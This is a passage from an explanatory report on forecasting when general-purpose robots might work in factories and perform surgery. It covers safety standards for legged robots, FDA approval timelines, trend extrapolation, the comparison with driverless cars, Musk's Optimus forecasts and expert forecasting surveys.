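or about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would partly fold at the knees, but it might weigh as much as an adult and be holding a metal part. A safer stop keeps the power on while the robot puts down its load, takes a step to steady itself and crouches. For those few seconds, everyone's safety depends on the balance software and the motors working properly. That is a much harder thing to certify than a switch that disconnects a motor.

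Existing standards don't address this problem. BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves about, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) also concluded that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when standing still.

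ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers robots on legs and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. By the summer of 2026 the draft had reached committee review, with wider comment, voting and publication still to come. Novanta, whose staff are helping to write the standard, gives a three-year timeline in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. That timeline started in July 2025, so it would end in mid-2028. A second part, on installing these robots in workplaces, will follow. A European version is also under way, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

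Companies can use legged robots before there is a safety standard for them. Figure's humanoids worked at BMW in 2025, and a plant can keep people away from a legged robot with the same fences it uses for robot arms. But part of the reason for buying a humanoid is to put it where people already work, and fences prevent that. Until there is a standard, each company has to make its own case that a falling robot won't hurt anyone, and the buyer shares the risk if that case is wrong. Wheeled bases that stay upright without power, such as the one under Agibot's G2, avoid most of this problem, although the robot must not tip over when it reaches out with a heavy part.

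In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protecting safety software against tampering. It also requires an outside body to check machinery in which software with "self-evolving behaviour", based on machine learning, performs a safety function. A humanoid whose balance software kept learning on the factory floor would probably need this check if it relied on that software to stop safely. It might not need the check if the maker had frozen the software before sale.

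### How much of the delay is regulation

Some evidence supports Musk's view that countries without unnecessary legal barriers will get robot surgeons sooner. Medtronic could sell Hugo in Europe from October 2021, about four years before it was cleared in the United States, and Hugo is now available in more than 35 countries. Autonomous robots could plausibly operate on patients in permissive countries years before they could operate on Americans. Companies can also run their first trials wherever they can get permission fastest.

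But gathering evidence took most of the time in Ottava's case. The FDA's review took 196 of the 617 days between permission for the trial and authorisation, so an instant decision would have saved about a third of that time. The same comparison for other steps, including announced factory pilots, shows how much surgery and factories differ.

| Step | Setting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA advice before a trial | Surgery | About 70 days |
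| FDA decision on a human trial | Surgery | 30 days |
| Ottava's trial and application | Surgery | 421 days |
| PMA review | Surgery | 287 to 409 days on average |
| Trials at GXO before the first deployment | Warehouses | Less than a year |
| Volvo's wider pilot before production use | Factory | About six months |
| First standard for balancing robots | Factory | About three years, to mid-2028 |

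If an autonomous surgical robot received permission for a pivotal trial on 5 December 2026, matched Ottava's 421 days, and then spent 300 days in PMA review, the FDA would approve it in late November 2028, just within Musk's three years. With a panel of outside experts and the 409-day average, approval would come in March 2029. That approval would cover one operation, based on a small trial that could not show the robot to be better than surgeons. For the all-surgery statement to be true, the same process would have to succeed in every specialty, followed by enough manufacturing, training and hospital purchases for the robots to outnumber human surgeons.

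Faster paperwork won't shorten the timetable much. Draft FDA goals for 2028 to 2032 keep the PMA target at 285 days and cut the 510(k) target from 128 days to 112, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA could save more time by accepting smaller trials. Regulation and evidence are harder to separate than either side suggests, because regulators decide how much evidence is enough. A country that accepted less evidence would have robots operating on patients sooner, but it would learn sooner whether they were better than surgeons only if its hospitals also recorded every injury and compared similar patients.

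Factories have less to wait for than hospitals. A standard in mid-2028 would arrive more than two years before the 2030 deadlines, and plants can use wheeled or fenced robots in the meantime. Safety rules could delay Hyundai's plan to have Atlas work beside people in 2028, but humanoids can't yet assemble a wiring harness for other reasons.

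## Making a forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

Ottava's timetable shows how soon the FDA could approve an autonomous surgical robot if nothing went wrong, but not how likely that is. Forecasters usually reach a date by extending a trend, looking at how long a similar technology took, or splitting the claim into steps and multiplying the probability of each.

### Extending a trend

A trend needs the same measurement over several years, and general-purpose robots have few of those. One comes from the Qwen team's simulated kitchens, where success on unpractised long tasks was 0.7 per cent for the 2024 model, 1.2 for the 2025 model and 14.9 for the 2026 model. A success rate can't grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100 per cent, so forecasters often extend the odds instead, meaning the number of successes per failure:

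odds = success rate ÷ (1 − success rate)

Between the 2025 and 2026 models, the odds of success rose from 0.012 to 0.175, a factor of about 14. If they rose by that factor every year, the success rate would be 72 per cent in 2027, 97 per cent in 2028 and about 99.99 per cent in 2030. That last figure is the rate factory owners want, and 2030 is when Samsung wants it. But between the 2024 and 2025 models, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.7.

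| Interval the forecaster extends | Yearly growth in the odds | Year the curve reaches 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2026 | 14.4 times | 2030 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 5.0 times | 2033 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.7 times | 2046 |

So three scores can support any date from 2030 to 2046. The calculation also assumes that the last failures will disappear as fast as the first ones, and robots' reliability record gives little reason to expect that.

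Forecasters can just as easily read a trend too cautiously. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He had underestimated progress partly because he didn't appreciate that, on a steady trend, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. He had also often forecast a rate halfway between the faster progress since 2024 and the slower progress before it, but the faster rate continued.

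A trend can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Simulated kitchens are also benchmarks, so robots might show a similar gap in factories.

### Driverless cars as the comparison

Driverless cars are the obvious comparison for general-purpose robots, because they also have to perceive and act in the physical world. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a talk in 1987 that already showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. A contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA made the idea look practical in 2007, and Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San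 Francisco.

Company leaders had expected all this much sooner. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) tracks 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had passed their dates by January 2026, some by as much as seven years, and he counts none as having come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes tell it what to do.

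His own forecast was wrong in the other direction. In 2018 he wrote that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco in 2024 that looked and felt like one. He points out that the cars still need human help and don't always stop where the passenger asks. Even so, paying passengers were riding in cars with nobody at the wheel years before his date, though years later than the executives had predicted.

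To predict a date for robots from this history, a forecaster has to decide which moment in it corresponds to today. If the September 2026 experiment on live rabbits is like the 1987 freeway drive, autonomous robots would reach the scale of Waymo's San Francisco fleet in 2065, but if it is like Brooks's 2012 ride, they would reach it in 2040. The comparison itself gives no way to tell which is right.

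Robots also differ from cars. Brooks notes that driving needs three controls, for steering, engine and brakes, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. A robot's hand also has to touch things with the right force, while a car has to avoid touching them. But a factory can fence off a robot, control the light and start with a single task, and today's robots begin with far better learning methods than cars had in 2012. A car in trouble can pull over and a factory robot can usually stop, but a surgical robot can't stop when an artery is bleeding. Most of these differences should make progress in factories faster than it was with cars. For surgery, some differences suggest faster progress and others slower, so the comparison gives a reason to doubt dates in the 2020s but doesn't support a specific date.

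The cars also show that many machines can need human help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The earlier calculation of how many robots one person can supervise was based on robots failing one at a time. Robots in one factory share power, Wi-Fi and software, so all of them could need help in the same minute. A surgeon supervising four operations could also be needed in all of them at once.

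Comparisons can also help forecast the number of robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate plausible production rates from similar products, the time needed to build factories and the supply of components. A simpler estimate uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which Brooks considers a very high rate for a complex technology. If humanoid output grew that fast from the 100,000 that China expects to build in 2026, it would reach 190,000 in 2028, for a three-year total of about 430,000. The world has roughly a million surgeons, so there would be too few robots to meet Musk's claim even if every one went into an operating room. But the answer again depends on the comparison chosen. Humanoid shipments have recently grown more than ten times as fast as Falcon 9 launches did, and Tesla is building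 a production line for a million robots a year.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who splits a claim into steps has to say what must happen for it to come true. For example, the several-tasks statement for factories requires that, by the end of 2030, one model of robot can switch between several tasks, including some assembly, at an average worker's pace and error rate. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the steps above it have succeeded.

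| Step | Chance (%) | Range (%) | Final answer across that range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the robot can do the tasks at a worker's pace | 70 | 50 to 85 | 21 to 36 |
| Reliability: it matches a worker's errors over full shifts and seldom needs help | 50 | 25 to 80 | 15 to 48 |
| Approval: safety rules let a plant use it | 95 | 90 to 100 | 28 to 32 |
| Numbers: the maker can supply a plant with enough robots | 90 | 80 to 98 | 27 to 33 |

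chance of the several-tasks statement = 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.30

Reliability affects the forecast most because its range is the widest. Failures among Xiaomi's robots fell to a fifth of their earlier level in four months, which supports the top of the range. But the bottom is also plausible, because how often people step in is mostly undisclosed, even for the best-documented deployments. Approval hardly affects the forecast, since a plant can use wheeled robots or put up a fence.

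The one-operation statement for surgery requires a robot to carry out a whole common operation on straightforward patients by December 2028, with results as good as an average surgeon's. These inputs are also illustrative.

| Step | Chance (%) | Range (%) | Final answer across that range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a robot does the whole operation in live animals by the end of 2027 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
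| Approval: some country lets it operate on patients by mid-2028 | 30 | 10 to 60 | 1 to 6 |
| Reliability: the supervising surgeon rarely has to step in | 40 | 20 to 60 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Numbers: doctors treat enough patients in time to compare the results | 50 | 30 to 70 | 1.8 to 4.2 |

chance of the one-operation statement = 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.03

Of the four inputs, the chance of getting permission to start on patients affects the answer most, but the deadline matters more than any of them. With four more years, the chances might be 80, 70, 60 and 90 per cent, and the answer would rise from 3 per cent to 30. Musk's claim about all surgery can be true only if the statement about one operation is true, so on the first set of inputs its chance would be below 3 per cent.

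This method tends to give answers that are too low, mainly because people forget that the steps go together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four steps a 60 per cent chance and multiplies them to get 13 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent was an average of two possible worlds. In one, robot learning goes well and each step has a 90 per cent chance. In the other it goes badly and each has 30. If the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of all four steps is

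½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ = 0.33

or two and a half times the forecaster's answer. Asking for each chance on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded avoids the error in principle, but people find it hard to imagine the success fully before they judge the next step.

Splitting a forecast into many steps also lowers the answer. Seven steps at 80 per cent each give 21 per cent, so a sceptic can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gives a 7 per cent chance that American respiratory infections will halve by 2040, because several hard requirements all have to hold. One of them is that somebody can measure the drop, which is needed to confirm the forecast but doesn't affect whether infections fall. The numbers step in the surgery table has the same weakness,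 and leaving it out would double the answer to 6 per cent.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

Musk has given dates for Optimus since he showed the first prototypes on 30 September 2022. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) and The Independent reported his early dates.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First production models could be available in 2023 | Tesla started production in October 2026 |
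| September 2022 | People could probably buy one "within three to five years" | No outside customer has one, and the five years end in September 2027 |
| 2024 | Sales in 2026 | Tesla now plans the first outside deliveries for the end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Better than the best surgeons in three years | Due in December 2028 |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Due in December 2027 |

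In four years of announcements, the robot's arrival has always been at least a year or so away. The forecast of production in 2023 allowed at most 15 months from the 2022 event, but production started after 49 months, more than three times as long. Musk's driverless taxis were also late. In 2019 he promised a fleet by the end of 2020. At the end of 2025, Tesla's paid taxis in Austin still had a safety monitor on board, according to Brooks. By October 2026, Tesla was reporting nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, according to ETV Bharat, so the promise is coming true more than five years late.

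Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that adding up to a year to their six-month forecasts would have worked well. This multiplies the forecast time by between one and three. Doing the same to Musk's three-year forecast about surgeons gives a date between December 2028 and December 2034, while correcting for the delay in Optimus production would give late 2035. These corrections assume that the event will happen eventually and that surgery is no harder to forecast than production, so they are more useful for showing that 2028 is probably wrong than for finding the right year.

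Musk's critics have a poor forecasting record too. Some said Tesla would never become a profitable car company. Musk's companies have often delivered late, but sometimes on a huge scale. Brooks admits he did not foresee how fast the total number of Falcon 9 launches would grow, from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, had still not reached orbit by then.

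### Forecasters who were too slow

On software, most forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd's evidence includes these forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
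| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, so the typical forecast missed by even more. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

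Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The median was also close on several other tests, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Forecasters did reasonably well a year ahead and badly over longer periods. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The largest misses were on abilities that a computer can test.

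### Whether those misses carry over to hands

The 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues allows a rare comparison of forecasts for physical and non-physical tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the survey's forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall, but they were too late for essay writing and too early for laundry folding. The median forecast for AI to write high-school essays was 2026, and AI was doing it in 2022. The forecast for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant was about 2022, and in 2023 nobody had yet managed it. Robots fold laundry now, but Figure's robots still fail a four-towel task more than a third of the time in unfamiliar homes.

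Two tasks are weak evidence, but driverless cars also arrived later than forecast, and there is a plausible reason for robotics to progress more slowly than software. A program can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in an afternoon and have another program check the answers, whereas a robot has to move real objects that somebody must put back, and its hardware wears out. Forecasters who underestimated software should therefore revise their forecasts most for the parts of robotics where software can also repeat and check attempts, such as planning, writing control code and training in simulation. They have less reason to revise their forecasts of reliability over a full shift, and least reason to revise those of surgical outcomes.

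Sceptics have also been wrong about robots. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a forecast that investment would trail off as makers struggled to sell useful products. Investors instead put in roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. The reviewers add that their doubts about deployment may still prove right. Money will buy more robots and more data, so underestimating investment partly means underestimating later progress.

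### What panels and markets forecast

Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would be able to do surgeons' work better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2053, which is 25 years after Musk's date. The question also set a lower bar than Musk's claim in one respect, because it asked what would be feasible, not whether hospitals would be using the machines in large numbers. The answer is ten years old, and the 2054 date for a famous mathematics problem suggests how wrong such a distant median can be. Still, the survey shows that researchers placed surgery among the last jobs that machines would take over.

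More recent forecasting questions mostly cover other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members as AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Early on, the institute asked them which of three scenarios would best match the world at the end of 2030. Even the slow scenario had autonomous systems in advanced factories doing specific, repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability. Single-purpose machines already do such work, so choosing that scenario reveals little about what a person expects of general-purpose robots. There was no option for people who expected even less progress.

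*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that leave out physical work. The question, asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026, defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Surgery and assembly fall outside the definition, so 2050 should not be quoted as a forecast for robot surgeons.

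The 2050 date is also uncertain. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Choosing between experts and superforecasters doesn't solve the problem, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022.

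The forecasting site Metaculus has a question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, on whether a robot on sale for less than $20,000 will be able to learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74 per cent. Such a robot could learn a task and still do it slowly or badly, so a yes would not establish even the one-task statement for factories. In Metaculus' employment forecasts, *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because of their speed, cost, energy use and dexterity, but sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Yann Riviere, another professional forecaster, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots.

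### Roboticists' own dates

Roboticists disagree as much as anyone. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is among the optimists. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that could run a household entirely on their own. He argues that robots will start with narrow useful jobs, learn from the experience and become useful for more jobs, which will give them more experience to learn from. Goldberg's plan for closing the data gap starts in much the same way, and the two differ mainly on how fast this process would go.

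Rodney Brooks expects far less. He wrote in March 2025 that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless engineers invent new mechanisms. He also disputes companies' adoption forecasts. One chief executive has said humanoids will be in 10 per cent of American homes by 2030, but Brooks says no technology has ever spread that fast.

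His dated forecasts are easier to check. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, Brooks keeps 2030 as the earliest year for dexterous robot hands to be generally available, and 2040 as the latest. He also gives 2030 as the earliest year for an expensive product that can get around almost any American home, and says even that date is in danger because no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can do this. Figure's September trials in rented homes partly address that objection, although the homes were tidy and the robots did only three chores.

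The word "pathetic" makes Brooks's 2036 forecast hard to score, as vague wording does for some claims by company leaders. He says that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. He also expects successful humanoids to have wheels, simple grippers and different shapes for different jobs, a description that fits Agibot's G2 well. If he is right, there could still be many useful factory robots, but not the robot surgeons Musk predicts.

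Brooks bases much of his caution on the speed of adoption. He says that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. When a commenter suggested that these cycles were shortening, he called that the "this time is different" mistake. AI chatbots are a strong counterexample for software, since two companies that sell them reached $100 billion in yearly revenue within four years of ChatGPT's release. Hardware has no such counterexample yet. A language model reaches a new user over an existing internet connection, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair every robot.

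### AI that speeds up research

The best argument for forecasting earlier dates than the record suggests is that AI now does part of the research. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. If so, robotics would benefit too, because its policies, simulators and control programs are software. In early examples, Claude programmed a robot dog in nine minutes and Gemini ran thousands of simulated trials.

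How much the help is worth depends on how much of the work it reaches. If a share f of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a new factory skill takes 12 months of software work and three months of tests at the plant. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the total falls from 15 months to 4.2, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Now suppose an autonomous operation takes three years of software work, then three years of animal tests, trials and review. The same AI cuts the total from six years to 3.3, a speed-up of only 1.8 times, and even if the software work took no time, the pace would only double. These durations are illustrative, but Ottava's trial, application and review alone took 617 days. The tenfold factor may also be generous, given Naam's evidence about real work.

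Physical testing can take less time too. Better simulators could catch faults before a robot touches anything, and more robots can share the testing. Seventy-five robots can finish in one shift the 30,000 cycles that would take one robot 75 shifts. Some tests can't be divided that way. A wear test of a million grasps takes about 116 days because a single hand has to do them all, and surgeons have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer returns within that time. Companies can start these tests on early versions while they improve the design, but a new hand may need a new wear test, and a retrained policy may need to be tested on new patients.
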